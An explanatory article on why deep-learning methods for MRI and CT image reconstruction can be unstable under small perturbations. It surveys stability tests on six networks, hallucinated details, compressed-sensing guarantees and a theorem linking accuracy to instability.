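# Instability of deep learning in image reconstruction and inverse problems

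## What is image reconstruction, and what makes a method unstable?

Image reconstruction means computing a picture from measurements that are not themselves a picture. A camera hardly needs it, because each point on the sensor receives light from one direction, but many scientific and medical instruments measure less directly. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner picks up radio signals from a whole slice of the body at once. An X-ray computed tomography (CT) scanner records how much of each beam passes through the patient. In both cases, a computer has to work out which object would have produced those measurements. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem because it works from effect back to cause. The same task arises in astronomy, geophysics and microscopy.

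For decades, reconstruction algorithms relied on assumptions about images that people wrote down by hand. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have increasingly trained neural networks on past images instead. These networks are fast and usually more accurate, but some of them change their output greatly when the input changes slightly. Stability tests published in 2020 made this problem widely known.

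### The measurement model

Most of the field works with one equation:

y = Ax + e

Here x is the unknown object, written as a list of N pixel values, y is the list of m recorded measurements, and e is noise. The forward operator A models how the instrument turns an object into measurements. The model here is linear, so A is a matrix with m rows and N columns. A reconstruction map is any rule, trained or not, that takes y and returns an image.

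In MRI the forward operator is essentially a Fourier transform. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. Broad stripes carry the overall shapes, and narrow ones carry edges and fine texture. The scanner records the strength of each pattern, or spatial frequency, in a space called k-space. A standard formula can compute the image from all of k-space, but filling k-space takes time. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) lists patient discomfort and blurring from movement among the problems with long scans. Many scans therefore record only part of k-space. Fourfold acceleration means recording about a quarter of the full data.

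In CT, each measurement is the total X-ray attenuation along one straight line through the body, and the measurements at one angle make up a projection. Using fewer angles or weaker beams lowers the radiation dose but gives the algorithm poorer data.

The equation is an idealisation. Heckel and colleagues point out that A is only partly known in practice, because of movement during the scan, errors in the path through k-space and an uneven magnetic field. An algorithm that relies on the wrong A starts with an error, whether or not it uses a neural network.

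### Undersampling and the kernel

Undersampling means taking fewer measurements than the image has unknowns. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical MRI case, in which an image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknowns and a scan that records a quarter of the data supplies 16,384 measurements. That leaves 49,152 independent ways to change the image without changing any measurement. All such changes make up the kernel of A, also called the null space. If z is in the kernel, then Az = 0 and A(x + z) = Ax, so the measurements are the same for x and x + z.

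In a simple example, an image has two pixels and the only measurement is their sum. If the sum is 10, the pixels could be 5 and 5, 2 and 8, or 10 and 0. The kernel consists of the changes that raise one pixel and lower the other by the same amount. The ambiguity would remain even if the sum were measured without noise.

For an MRI scanner with one receiving coil, the kernel contains every image built entirely from frequencies that the scan skipped. Such an image can look like a small mark rather than stripes, because thousands of waves can add up in one place and cancel almost everywhere else. Real scanners usually have several coils, each more sensitive to the tissue nearest to it. A technique from the 1990s called parallel imaging uses these differences to recover some of what the scan skipped, but past a certain acceleration, noise overwhelms the result.

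### Ill-conditioning

Sensitivity to noise is a separate problem, and it can arise even when the kernel is trivial, meaning that it contains only the zero image. A forward operator is ill-conditioned when some large changes to the image barely change the measurements. Deblurring a photograph is the usual example. Blur weakens fine detail without quite destroying it, so without noise exactly one sharp image would fit the data.

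If the operator A shrinks one pattern by a factor of 1,000, an algorithm must multiply the corresponding measurement by 1,000 to restore it, and this multiplies the noise as well. Noise of size 0.01 becomes an error of size 10 in the image. The singular values of A are the factors by which it scales such patterns (0.001 in this example), and patterns in the kernel have a factor of zero. Less noisy hardware helps with ill-conditioning, but it cannot recover patterns in the kernel.

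*Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024), an overview of the field, leaves open for future research whether the most damaging disturbances lie along patterns with small singular values, as one might expect. They may not, because networks that classify images are also vulnerable to disturbances made of broad, low-frequency patterns, which the operator transmits well in many imaging problems.

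### How classical methods choose among the candidates

An image can fit the data and still be a poor reconstruction. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004), in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, showed this with a standard test picture, a simplified cross-section of a head made of uniform grey regions. They kept its frequencies along only 22 radial lines, with 512 samples on each. Setting the missing frequencies to zero gives an image that agrees with every sample but has severe artefacts throughout.

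A classical method therefore adds a preference. In its common form it looks for the image x that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The first term enforces data consistency, the requirement that the reconstructed image reproduce the recorded measurements. The regulariser R is larger for less plausible images, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Tikhonov regularisation takes R(x) = ‖x‖², the sum of the squared pixel values. It multiplies a pattern with singular value σ by σ/(σ² + λ) instead of 1/σ. With σ = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the multiplier falls from 1,000 to about 0.1, so the noise of 0.01 now adds an error of only 0.001. However, a real feature with this pattern is also reduced to about one ten-thousandth of its true strength. Tikhonov regularisation is stable because it suppresses the patterns that the instrument barely detects. It adds nothing in the kernel, so for undersampled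 k-space it produces a slightly dimmed version of the zero-filled image.

Sparse regularisation can do more. It seeks an image that fits the data and has few non-zero coefficients in a chosen representation, for instance wavelets, which are small localised ripples of different sizes. Directly searching for the fewest non-zero coefficients would mean checking an exponential number of combinations, so in practice the algorithm minimises the sum of their absolute values, which a computer can do efficiently. Total variation minimisation applies the same idea to differences between neighbouring pixels, and so favours images with few jumps in brightness. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

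minimise ‖∇x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖ ≤ η

where ∇x is the list of brightness differences and η is the assumed noise level. For the head picture with 22 radial lines, the noiseless version of this method returned the original exactly. The picture suits the method perfectly, of course, since it consists of flat regions with sharp borders. Real anatomy does not.

### The compressed-sensing guarantee

The theory behind such recoveries is called compressed sensing, and its central result on noise comes from Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*. If the noise has size at most η, the reconstruction satisfies

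‖reconstruction − x‖ ≤ C · η

so the error is at most a constant times the noise level. In their worked cases C is about 8.8 or 10.5. They also argue that no method can do fundamentally better against arbitrary noise: even if an oracle revealed which coefficients were non-zero, an error of about the size of the noise would remain.

The guarantee requires a sparse image, a known bound on the noise, and a forward operator that roughly preserves the size of every sufficiently sparse image, a property known as restricted isometry. The difference between two sparse images is itself fairly sparse, so restricted isometry prevents it from lying in or near the operator's kernel. Two different sparse images therefore cannot have nearly the same measurements. For an image that is only approximately sparse, the theorem adds an error term that depends on the neglected coefficients and remains even without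 noise.

Which frequencies the scanner records matters as much as how many. Candes and colleagues give a counterexample in their 2004 paper, using a signal of length 256 with 16 equal, evenly spaced spikes. If the scanner records every frequency except the multiples of 16, all 240 measurements are zero. The signal is sparse and the data are almost complete, but the data can't distinguish the spikes from an empty signal. Choosing frequencies at random makes such a failure very unlikely, which is why the theorems for Fourier data assume random sampling.

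The guarantee does not certify any particular scan. For random Fourier samples, the 2005 theorem allows on the order of n/(log N)⁶ non-zero coefficients, where n is the number of samples and N the number of pixels. With 16,384 samples, 65,536 pixels and the unspecified constant set to one, that is less than a single coefficient. Recovery works far better in practice. In the numerical experiments of 2004, on noiseless signals with up to a few thousand entries, it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the number of non-zero entries was at most an eighth of the number of samples. The theorem proves that stable recovery from incomplete data is possible and explains why, but the stability of a given scanner's software still has to be tested.

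### Reconstruction by trained networks

Classical methods can be slow, and their hand-written preferences do not suit every type of scan. A trained network replaces the preference with examples. Researchers collect pairs (yᵢ, xᵢ) of measurements and true images, and then adjust the network Ψ to make the average of

‖Ψ(yᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

as small as possible, often with a mild penalty on large network weights.

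This training loss measures, pixel by pixel and on average, how close the network's outputs are to the training images. It does not measure how the output changes when yᵢ changes a little, unless the training data include such changes, and it does not require the output to reproduce the measurements. If two training images share the same measurements, the loss is lowest when the network returns their average, which may resemble neither. A network can also omit a small feature with little increase in the loss, since a lesion of 5 by 5 pixels fills less than 0.04 per cent of a 256 by 256 image. The usual quality scores have the same weakness. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, observe that false details are often too small to show up in root mean squared error or in structural similarity, a score meant to track how alike two images look.

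Designs differ mainly in how much of the known physics they include. A fully learned network includes none of it. AUTOMAP, an early and much-discussed example, maps k-space data directly to an image and has to learn the Fourier relationship from examples. This requires many weights. For the 256 by 256 scan above, a single layer connecting every measurement to every pixel would have more than a billion.

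A post-processing network cleans up a crude image computed by a fixed formula, such as the zero-filled image in MRI. The network is usually a U-Net, which processes the image at several scales. The method uses the forward operator only to compute the crude image, and the basic design does not later compare the result with the measurements.

An unrolled network does make that comparison, repeatedly. Its layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm. In the variational network, one of the first for MRI, each step has the form

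xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − s·Aᴴ(Axₜ − y) + CNNₜ(xₜ)

where s is a learned step size, Aᴴ is the conjugate transpose of A, and CNNₜ is a small trained network. The middle term pulls the image towards agreement with the data. Heckel and colleagues count unrolled designs among the best performers in MRI. Their use of physics has a limit that follows from the algebra: the middle term can never add anything from the kernel. Whatever part of the final image lies there came from the trained blocks, and the measurements cannot confirm or refute it.

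Generative methods learn what images in general look like, then search for one that both looks typical and fits the measurements. Diffusion models, the best-known recent kind, start from random noise and remove it step by step, correcting the image along the way to better fit the measurements. Such a method can return two different images when run twice on the same measurements. Iagaru and colleagues therefore treat it as a map from a measurement to a set of images, and judge it by the worst image in the set, because in some applications even one false reconstruction is a problem. Other families include plug-and-play methods, which insert a ready-made denoiser into a classical algorithm, and methods that train without complete reference images.

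### Instability, hallucination and distribution shift

The standard measure of sensitivity is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change near a given measurement. For a reconstruction map Ψ, a measurement y and a radius ε, it is the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of

‖Ψ(z) − Ψ(y)‖ / ‖z − y‖

over all z that differ from y by at most ε. If the constant is 10, a disturbance of size 0.01 moves the image by at most 0.1. Instability is a large change in the reconstructed image caused by a small change in the measurements, so an unstable map has a large local Lipschitz constant somewhere that matters. No agreed number separates stable from unstable, and the constant depends on the units of measurement, so it is most useful for comparing maps for the same instrument.

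A worst-case (or adversarial) perturbation is a small change to the input, found by optimisation, that damages the reconstruction as much as possible. Genzel and colleagues set a noise limit η and search for the e with ‖e‖ ≤ η that moves Ψ(Ax + e) furthest from the true x. The search improves e step by step and can get stuck before it reaches the worst case, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the most damaging result. Any harmful perturbation they find proves that the method has a weakness, but the search can miss one, so finding none is little evidence that the method is stable.

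A hallucination is a realistic-looking detail in the reconstruction that is absent from the true object. In medicine it can produce a false positive, such as a tumour that the patient does not have. The opposite error, a false negative, occurs when the method washes out a real detail. Iagaru and colleagues concede that the boundary is not sharp. A feature that does not strictly match the data may be unacceptable for quantitative measurement but still useful for diagnosis, so what counts as a hallucination depends partly on how the image is used.

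Hallucination and instability are different failures, and a method can have one without the other. A program that ignores its input and always returns the same image of a healthy brain has a Lipschitz constant of zero. It is as stable as a method can be, but its images provide no evidence about the patient. An unstable network, on the other hand, may respond to a disturbance with an image so corrupted that any radiologist would immediately reject it. Such an image is less likely to deceive anyone.

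Distribution shift is a difference between the data a method was trained or tuned on and the data it is used on, such as a different scanner, body part or pattern of k-space samples. It can reduce image quality even when nothing has disturbed the measurements. Quality can also vary without any obvious shift. Gottschling and colleagues describe methods that do very well on some images and much worse on others close to them.

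### Why a reconstruction network is not like a misled classifier

Worst-case perturbations first became famous in image classification, where an invisible change to a photograph can make a network give it the wrong label. Genzel and colleagues were puzzled by the assumption that reconstruction networks share this weakness. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so on any gradual path from a picture of a stop sign to a picture of a speed limit sign, the label must flip at some point, and near that point a tiny change can change the label. A reconstruction map, by contrast, returns an image, which can change as gradually as the measurements do. For many inverse problems, compressed sensing also shows that an accurate and stable map exists, and network designers often use the corresponding algorithms as templates.

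Every photograph in an image classifier's training set has a correct label, so there is a definite function for the network to learn. Gottschling and colleagues point out that an inverse problem may have no such function. If the measurement operator's kernel is nontrivial, two different images can have the same measurements, and no rule can recover both. If two different images have measurements that are very close but not identical, a rule can recover both accurately, but it must be unstable.

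## What did the first stability tests find?

An early warning came from a CT study by Huang, Würfl and colleagues (2018), *Some Investigations on Robustness of Deep Learning in Limited Angle Tomography*. They studied scans in which an obstacle keeps the scanner from rotating all the way around the patient. They simulated 120-degree scans and trained a U-Net to clean up the resulting crude images, using 221 noise-free slices from 17 patients. On a noise-free test slice, the network restored the body's outline well and clearly showed a simulated lesion with a 3 mm radius.

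The researchers then added Poisson noise, the ordinary random variation in how many X-ray photons reach a detector. The output still looked realistic, but the lesion had almost vanished and part of the skin had moved by up to 1 cm. This was partly due to distribution shift, since the training data contained no noise. After retraining on noisy data, the network showed the lesion again, but smoothed.

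Retraining did not protect the network against small changes to the crude image designed to erase the lesion from the output. Huang and colleagues searched for such a change, penalising changes at the lesion itself most heavily. The lesion was still visible in the changed crude image, but both the original and the retrained network removed it. The researchers thought such a change was unlikely in a real clinic, and their evidence came from one network design and one test patient.

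Antun, Renna and colleagues set out a general test in their 2019 preprint, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, and applied it to six networks for MRI and CT. The final version, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (2020), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

In their test, they search for worst-case perturbations, insert a small visible detail to check whether the network erases it, and change the number of samples, which is a form of distribution shift. They call a failure in any of these three parts an instability, but only the search for perturbations measures instability in the narrower sense defined earlier.

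### The search for a worst-case perturbation

The search starts with an image x, its measurements y = Ax and a network Ψ. It looks for a faint image r such that Ψ(A(x + r)) differs greatly from Ψ(Ax). One option is to look for the smallest r that changes the output by at least a fixed amount, but for some amounts no such r exists. Another is to fix a limit on the size of r and maximise the change, much as Genzel and colleagues later did. Antun and colleagues chose a single score that rewards damage and penalises size:

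Q(r) = ½‖Ψ(y + Ar) − p‖² − ½λ‖r‖²

Here p is a reference image, either the undisturbed reconstruction Ψ(y) or the true image x, and λ sets how much a larger disturbance lowers the score. If p is Ψ(y), the score is positive exactly when the output changes by more than √λ times the size of r. A high score therefore suggests a large ratio of output change to input change, which the local Lipschitz constant measures.

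The computer raises the score by gradient ascent:

1. It starts from a faint random image r and sets a second image v, the running step, to zero.
2. It computes the gradient ∇Q(r), the direction in which a small change of r raises the score fastest. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally computes how to adjust a network's weights, here computes how to adjust its input.
3. It replaces v by γv + s·∇Q(r), where s is a step size, and then adds v to r. With γ = 0.9, most of the previous step carries over, so the search speeds up in directions that keep raising the score.
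4. It repeats the second and third steps a chosen number of times.

The method has no stopping rule. Stopping earlier gives a milder disturbance, so the team could produce a series of increasingly strong disturbances from the same search. They stopped after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps for the network called Deep MRI, while 12 to 24 steps were enough for AUTOMAP in one experiment. The outcome also depends on the settings. AUTOMAP produced visibly different artefacts when the team switched p from one reference image to the other.

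A disturbance in the image represents a real change in the object, such as a slight movement or a small anatomical difference, while a disturbance in the measurements represents noise or faulty equipment. Antun and colleagues searched for disturbances r to the image x, because anyone can then compare x with x + r and judge the result. The correct reconstruction is x + r, which looks almost the same as x.

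Searching over changes to the image rather than changes to the measurements makes little difference for single-coil MRI. With the usual scaling of the Fourier transform, any disturbance e of the measurements equals A applied to the image Aᴴe, which has the same size as e. The choice matters more in CT, because a small error in the measurements can correspond to a large change in the image, which a search confined to small image changes can miss.

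### Inserted details and extra samples

To test for missing details, Antun and colleagues drew card suits or the words "CAN U SEE IT" on an image, computed the measurements of the altered image, and checked whether the marks were still clear in the reconstruction. This test needs no optimisation. They reason that letters are fine details and hard to recover, so a network that recovers them will probably recover other details of the same size. This inference is limited because the marks are clearly visible by design, while a tumour may be faint, and because a network trained only on anatomy might lose letters but keep tumours.

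When a network loses the marks, its image changes too little in response to a noticeable change in the measurements, which is the opposite of how an unstable network fails.

The sampling test ran networks on fewer and more samples than in training. This matters in practice because Philips MRI scanners with compressed sensing let the user choose the amount of undersampling for each scan, and with classical methods more data normally gives a better image. The team plotted the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures pixel-by-pixel error on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR is better, and a 10 dB increase means a mean squared error ten times smaller. Most of the networks can accept a different number of samples because a fixed formula first turns the measurements into a crude image. AUTOMAP has no such step, so the team could not include it.

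In the first two parts, a classical method based on sparse regularisation reconstructed the same data. If it succeeded where the network failed, the task's ill-conditioning could not fully explain the failure. The team did not search for disturbances aimed at the classical method. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) later did so in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*.

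### The six networks and their results

All six networks date from 2017 and 2018. Antun and colleagues chose them because they performed well and varied in design, training data and sampling.

| Network | Training images | Data recorded | Worst-case perturbation | Inserted detail | More samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI | 60% | Severe damage | Kept | Not possible |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI | 20% | No result given | Badly blurred | Worse |
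| Deep MRI | Heart MRI | 33% | Severe damage | Kept | Better |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI, 15 coils | 15% | Severe damage | Moderate loss | No gain |
| Ell 50 | Synthetic ellipses, CT | 50 lines | No result given | Lost | Much worse |
| Med 50 | Patient CT | 50 lines | Moderate damage | No result given | Worse |

The "lines" in CT are projection angles. AUTOMAP is a fully learned network. DAGAN, Ell 50 and Med 50 are U-Net-type post-processing networks, and the last two differ only in their training images. Deep MRI and MRI-VN are unrolled networks.

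The designers of four of the networks supplied or published the trained weights. Antun and colleagues trained DAGAN themselves from its published instructions. They also trained MRI-VN, but gave it only 15 per cent of the data, although its designers had used 25 and 33 per cent. That harder task may partly explain its trouble with fine detail.

Deep MRI gave the most troubling result in the tests with worst-case perturbations. The strongest of its three perturbations was almost invisible in the image, but it distorted the reconstruction so badly that a clinician would reject it. The weakest was completely invisible and did less damage, but its artefacts were hard to dismiss as physically impossible.

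Deep MRI also shows that data consistency guarantees little. Its final step copies the recorded k-space values into the reconstruction, so the damaged image reproduced the disturbed measurements exactly. At the recorded frequencies, the image could change only by the tiny disturbance, so the rest of the damage was at the unrecorded frequencies, which make up the kernel.

To test AUTOMAP, the team drew a faint heart on a brain image and then added four disturbances of increasing strength to the measurements. Without a disturbance the network showed the heart, but as the disturbance grew, the heart faded and then disappeared. Both the disturbances and the damage looked like white noise, a common artefact in MRI, so a radiologist would have little reason to suspect that the network had erased something. Training AUTOMAP with white noise added to the measurements had not prevented this failure.

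A barely visible disturbance also produced misleading artefacts in MRI-VN. Med 50 was less sensitive, though its artefacts were still severe. This ranking is rough because the searches used different settings, with λ at 0.001 for Deep MRI and 20 for Med 50. The study also describes this search only for networks in which it found a weakness, so four failures out of four can't be used to estimate how often such networks fail. The same disturbances did no comparable damage to the classical reconstructions.

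**Inserted details.** Ell 50 erased every inserted mark. Antun and colleagues did not find this entirely surprising, because its training images contained only ellipses. The failure therefore reflects distribution shift as much as missing detail. DAGAN blurred the marks heavily. MRI-VN did somewhat better, and the detail it lost was consistent with a general weakness in reconstructing fine detail.

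However, networks can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar content. Deep MRI reproduced text and symbols absent from its training images, even when the team lowered the sampling from 33 to 25 per cent. AUTOMAP also preserved the inserted heart. The two networks that preserved details best were among the most damaged by worst-case perturbations. Antun and colleagues note that networks that were very stable in one of these tests tended to be very unstable in the other.

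The team also tested how the number of samples affected image quality. For Ell 50, they simulated 25 ellipse images with 1,000 projection angles each and kept subsets ranging from every second angle to every thirtieth. Quality fell steeply as the number of angles rose above the 50 used in training. Med 50 declined less steeply, DAGAN also got worse, and MRI-VN stopped improving. Only Deep MRI gave better images with more data, as classical methods do.

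The design of the networks suggests part of the reason. Ell 50, Med 50 and DAGAN learn a correction to the crude image. With more samples, the crude image has weaker artefacts, but the learned correction probably still fits the stronger ones from training. Deep MRI copies in every recorded value, so each new sample replaces an estimate with real data. MRI-VN also uses the recorded data at every step but did not improve with more samples, so using the recorded data cannot be the full explanation. Training may account for the difference, since Deep MRI was trained on many random sampling patterns, all at 33 per cent, while MRI-VN was trained on one regular pattern.

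### How far the conclusions reach

Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods" for image reconstruction. Every network they tested failed on worst-case perturbations, inserted details or both. They found no type of artefact common to all the networks, so a radiologist cannot learn a single warning sign. They also argued that a network needs retraining for every sampling pattern, sampling rate and image size, so one scanner could need hundreds of networks.

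The experiments prove that well-regarded networks can fail in these ways. The evidence for the word "typically" is weaker, because it comes from five distinct designs that the team picked by hand. The team acknowledged in the 2019 preprint that the sample was too small for a conclusion about all architectures. Anders Hansen, who led the work with Ben Adcock, put the claim more strongly in a 2020 statement from the University of Cambridge, saying the team had developed the test to verify their thesis that deep learning would be "universally unstable in medical imaging". He also named patient movement as a possible cause of a harmful disturbance, but the team generated the disturbances in these experiments by optimisation and did not simulate a moving patient.

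The preprint said that such failures "may or may not be rare" in practice and called for large statistical tests. By 2020 the heading of that point had become "Instabilities are not necessarily rare events". The main new evidence was an experiment on Deep MRI. The team took its weakest harmful disturbance and added random noise a quarter as large, and the same artefact appeared. The network therefore fails throughout some region around that disturbance, not just at one exact pattern that a real scan would never hit, so random disturbances have a non-zero chance of falling within it.

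A non-zero chance can still be extremely small, especially when a disturbance has tens of thousands of independent components. Antun and colleagues said that estimating it may be very difficult, because a real disturbance combines ordinary noise with movement, anatomical differences and equipment faults. They did not argue for abandoning learned reconstruction, and they accepted that large tests of a particular network might show that it rarely fails.

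### Later runs on other networks

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction*, repeated all three parts on Ell 50 and DAGAN, which they retrained for 10 per cent sampling. Both networks blurred or lost inserted text, and both got worse when given more data than in training. Wu and colleagues also reported the two perturbation results missing from the original study. Small disturbances distorted edges in Ell 50's images and damaged DAGAN's images more. Since both networks did badly on details and on perturbations, doing badly on one does not make a network do well on the other. However, the disturbed images also contained inserted marks, so the two kinds of damage partly overlap.

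One of the MRI cases also shows a weakness in the inserted-detail test. With only 10 per cent of the data, the words "CAN U SEE IT" were hard to read in the classical method's reconstruction too. An illegible detail may therefore be due to a lack of data rather than a fault in the network, which is why the test needs a classical method for comparison.

Researchers have since applied parts of the test to MoDL, an unrolled network from 2018 that alternates a trained denoiser with a data-consistency step. Wu and colleagues found that MoDL, like Deep MRI, coped well with inserted details but not with worst-case perturbations. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)*, trained MoDL and several other methods at fourfold acceleration and then tested them at twofold to eightfold. Every method scored best at fourfold. Even with twice as much data,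 at twofold acceleration, they gave worse images, although a diffusion model deteriorated less than most. MoDL also gave worse results on unperturbed data when it ran for 16 steps instead of the 8 used in training.

*Self-supervised Deep Unrolled Reconstruction Using Regularization by Denoising* (2022) also applied the test to methods that learn without clean reference images, combining the inserted words with worst-case perturbations. It reports that the perturbations corrupted the whole image for two existing methods, Noise2Noise and RARE, while the paper's own network, DURED-Net, still gave faithful images.

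Some later "stability tests" do not search for harmful disturbances. *LAMA-Net* (2025) cites the 2020 tests and reports good results for a CT network, but it uses inserted structures and random Gaussian noise, so the results provide little evidence about worst-case disturbances.

Antun and colleagues ran their tests before diffusion models existed for MRI. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) tested one indirectly in *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction*. They optimised disturbances against two other networks, then gave the disturbed brain scans to the diffusion model. A disturbance of at most 1 per cent of the size of the measurements distorted the grey matter in its images. Disturbances made for one network also damaged images from separately trained networks, so the weakness is not specific to one set of weights.

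In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) searched for small disturbances that would make networks add a specific false detail. They tried to produce a short white line in the middle of knee and brain images while leaving the rest unchanged. They attacked a U-Net and the end-to-end variational network (E2E-VarNet), a 2020 successor to MRI-VN. To check that the disturbances were small, they compared the zero-filled images with and without them. The average PSNR was at least 50 dB for every network and dataset, which means the images were practically identical.

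The reconstructions differed far more. For brain scans, the average PSNR between the undisturbed and disturbed reconstructions was 26 dB with the U-Net and about 42 dB with E2E-VarNet. The damage often spread well beyond the intended line. In some knee images the shape of the joint changed, and some brain images showed folds that the patient did not have.

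## Why can an accurate network be unstable?

An accurate network can be unstable partly for a reason that applies to any reconstruction method. A method that recovers two clearly different images from almost identical measurements must be unstable. Gottschling and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem in their 2020 preprint, which they later revised heavily and published in *SIAM Review* in 2025. It is Theorem 4.5 in the December 2023 text.

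### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a continuous reconstruction map Ψ and two images, x and x′. It assumes that, for some small number η,

‖Ψ(Ax) − x‖ < η, ‖Ψ(Ax′) − x′‖ < η and ‖Ax − Ax′‖ ≤ η

This means that the map recovers both images with an error below η, and that their measurements differ by at most η. Then, for every radius ε ≥ η, the local Lipschitz constant of Ψ at the measurement Ax is at least

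(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / ε

The proof uses only the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Going from x to x′ by way of the two reconstructions gives

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − Ψ(Ax)‖ + ‖Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)‖ + ‖Ψ(Ax′) − x′‖

The first and last terms on the right are each below η, so the middle term, which is the distance between the two outputs, must exceed ‖x − x′‖ − 2η. The two inputs, Ax and Ax′, are at most η apart, and so at most ε apart. Dividing the output distance by the input distance gives a ratio above the stated bound, and the local Lipschitz constant is the largest such ratio within radius ε.

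The inputs are at most η apart, so the same argument works with η in the denominator. Gottschling and colleagues use this stronger form in the later text. The two forms agree when ε = η.

If the two measurements are identical, Ψ returns the same image for both, so the assumptions can hold only if x and x′ are less than 2η apart. The bound is then negative, which makes it trivial. The theorem therefore matters for pairs whose difference is close to the kernel but not in it.

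The proof doesn't refer to layers, weights or training, so the result covers classical methods too. It also doesn't depend on how one measures distance. Gottschling and colleagues remark that if someone found a formula for how different two images look to the human eye, the theorem would hold for that formula.

Because Ψ is continuous, the bound extends to all measurements in some ball around Ax. The theorem doesn't establish the ball's size or how often ordinary noise reaches such a region. For undersampled Fourier data, a corollary in the preprint shows that the ball has a radius of at least r if x has no component in the kernel, Ψ recovers every image within a distance r of x, and all these images have measurements within η of Ax′. However, these conditions can hold only if r is no larger than η, so the guaranteed region is small.

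The theorem also links instability to false details. Let e = A(x′ − x), which has size at most η. Adding e to the measurements of x gives exactly the measurements of x′, so the map returns something very close to x′. If x′ is x with a tumour added, this is a false positive. Swapping the two images gives a false negative. Neither error is clearly the map's fault, because with noise of this size nobody could tell from the measurements alone which image is the true one.

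### A two-pixel example

Suppose an instrument records the first of two pixels at full brightness and the second at one hundredth of its brightness:

A(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0.01·x₂)

The image (1, 0) gives the measurements (1, 0), and the image (1, 1) gives (1, 0.01). The images are a distance of 1 apart, but their measurements are only 0.01 apart. With η = ε = 0.01, any map that recovers both images to within 0.01 has a local Lipschitz constant of at least

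(1 − 0.02) / 0.01 = 98

The exact inverse multiplies the second measurement by 100 and has a constant of 100, so the bound is nearly tight. Noise of 0.01 in that measurement can change the second pixel from black to full brightness.

A smaller multiplier makes the map more stable but dims the second pixel. The image (1, 0) comes back correctly in every case below.

| Multiplier for the second measurement | Output for the image (1, 1) | Error | Change caused by noise of 0.01 |
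|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | (1, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

In each row the error and the change add up to 1. A more sophisticated map can divide the error differently between the two images, but by the triangle inequality the two errors and the change between the outputs add up to at least 1. The same rule applies to Tikhonov regularisation. With λ = 0.0001, it multiplies the second measurement by 50 and so loses half the brightness of that pixel.

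### The trade-off when there is no kernel

The two-pixel instrument takes as many measurements as the image has pixels, and its kernel is trivial. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues analysed problems of this type, which include deblurring, in *To be or not to be stable, that is the question* (2022; published in the *SIAM Journal on Scientific Computing* in 2025).

They let η be the largest error that a method makes on noise-free measurements of any admissible image. Their stability constant C is the largest value of

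(‖Ψ(Ax + e) − x‖ − η) / ‖e‖

over all admissible images x and all noise e of size at most ε. It measures how much error the noise adds, per unit of noise, beyond what the method would get wrong anyway. The local Lipschitz constant measures how far the output moves, whether or not the movement makes the image worse. Evangelista and colleagues call a method stable at noise level ε if C is below 1, so that noise never adds more error than its own size.

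Their trade-off theorem takes two admissible images whose measurements differ by e, with ‖e‖ ≤ ε, and gives

C ≥ (‖A†e‖ − 2η) / ‖e‖

Here A† is the pseudo-inverse of A. In these problems it recovers every image exactly from noise-free data, so A†e is the difference between the two images. The proof again uses the triangle inequality.

For the two-pixel instrument, with brightness between 0 and 1, the theorem gives C ≥ (1 − 2η)/0.01 at a noise level of 0.01. A method can be stable at that level only if η exceeds 0.495, so it gets some image wrong by about half the full brightness even without noise. A method with a worst error of 0.1 stops being stable once the noise reaches about 0.002.

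The threshold of 1 is partly arbitrary. Multiplying all the measurements by ten makes C ten times smaller, even though the method is essentially the same. Rescaling can therefore change whether a method counts as "stable", but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

Evangelista and colleagues also derive a simpler condition that involves only the smallest singular value of A, but they assume that every possible array of numbers is an admissible image. Tikhonov regularisation, one of the most common ways to gain stability, then has an unlimited worst-case error because it dims brighter images by a larger amount, so the condition cannot be used to assess it.

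### A tumour that barely shows in the data

Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in 2020 with a small experiment. They used one-dimensional signals of 512 points, each like one row of an image, and 77 Fourier measurements, mostly at low frequencies. Their "tumour" was a short burst of rapid variation. It had a norm of 0.4, but its measurements had a norm of 0.005566, about 72 times smaller.

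The training set contained 75 randomly generated curves with a few jumps, plus copies of six of them with the tumour added. The researchers included these six dangerous pairs on purpose. They trained a U-Net-like network for 100,000 passes through the set, until it could recover signals both with and without the tumour. If the network recovered one of these pairs exactly, its local Lipschitz constant would be at least 72.

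The network then failed in both ways the theorem predicts. A small disturbance to the measurements of a healthy signal made a tumour appear in the reconstruction, and another disturbance removed a tumour that was really there.

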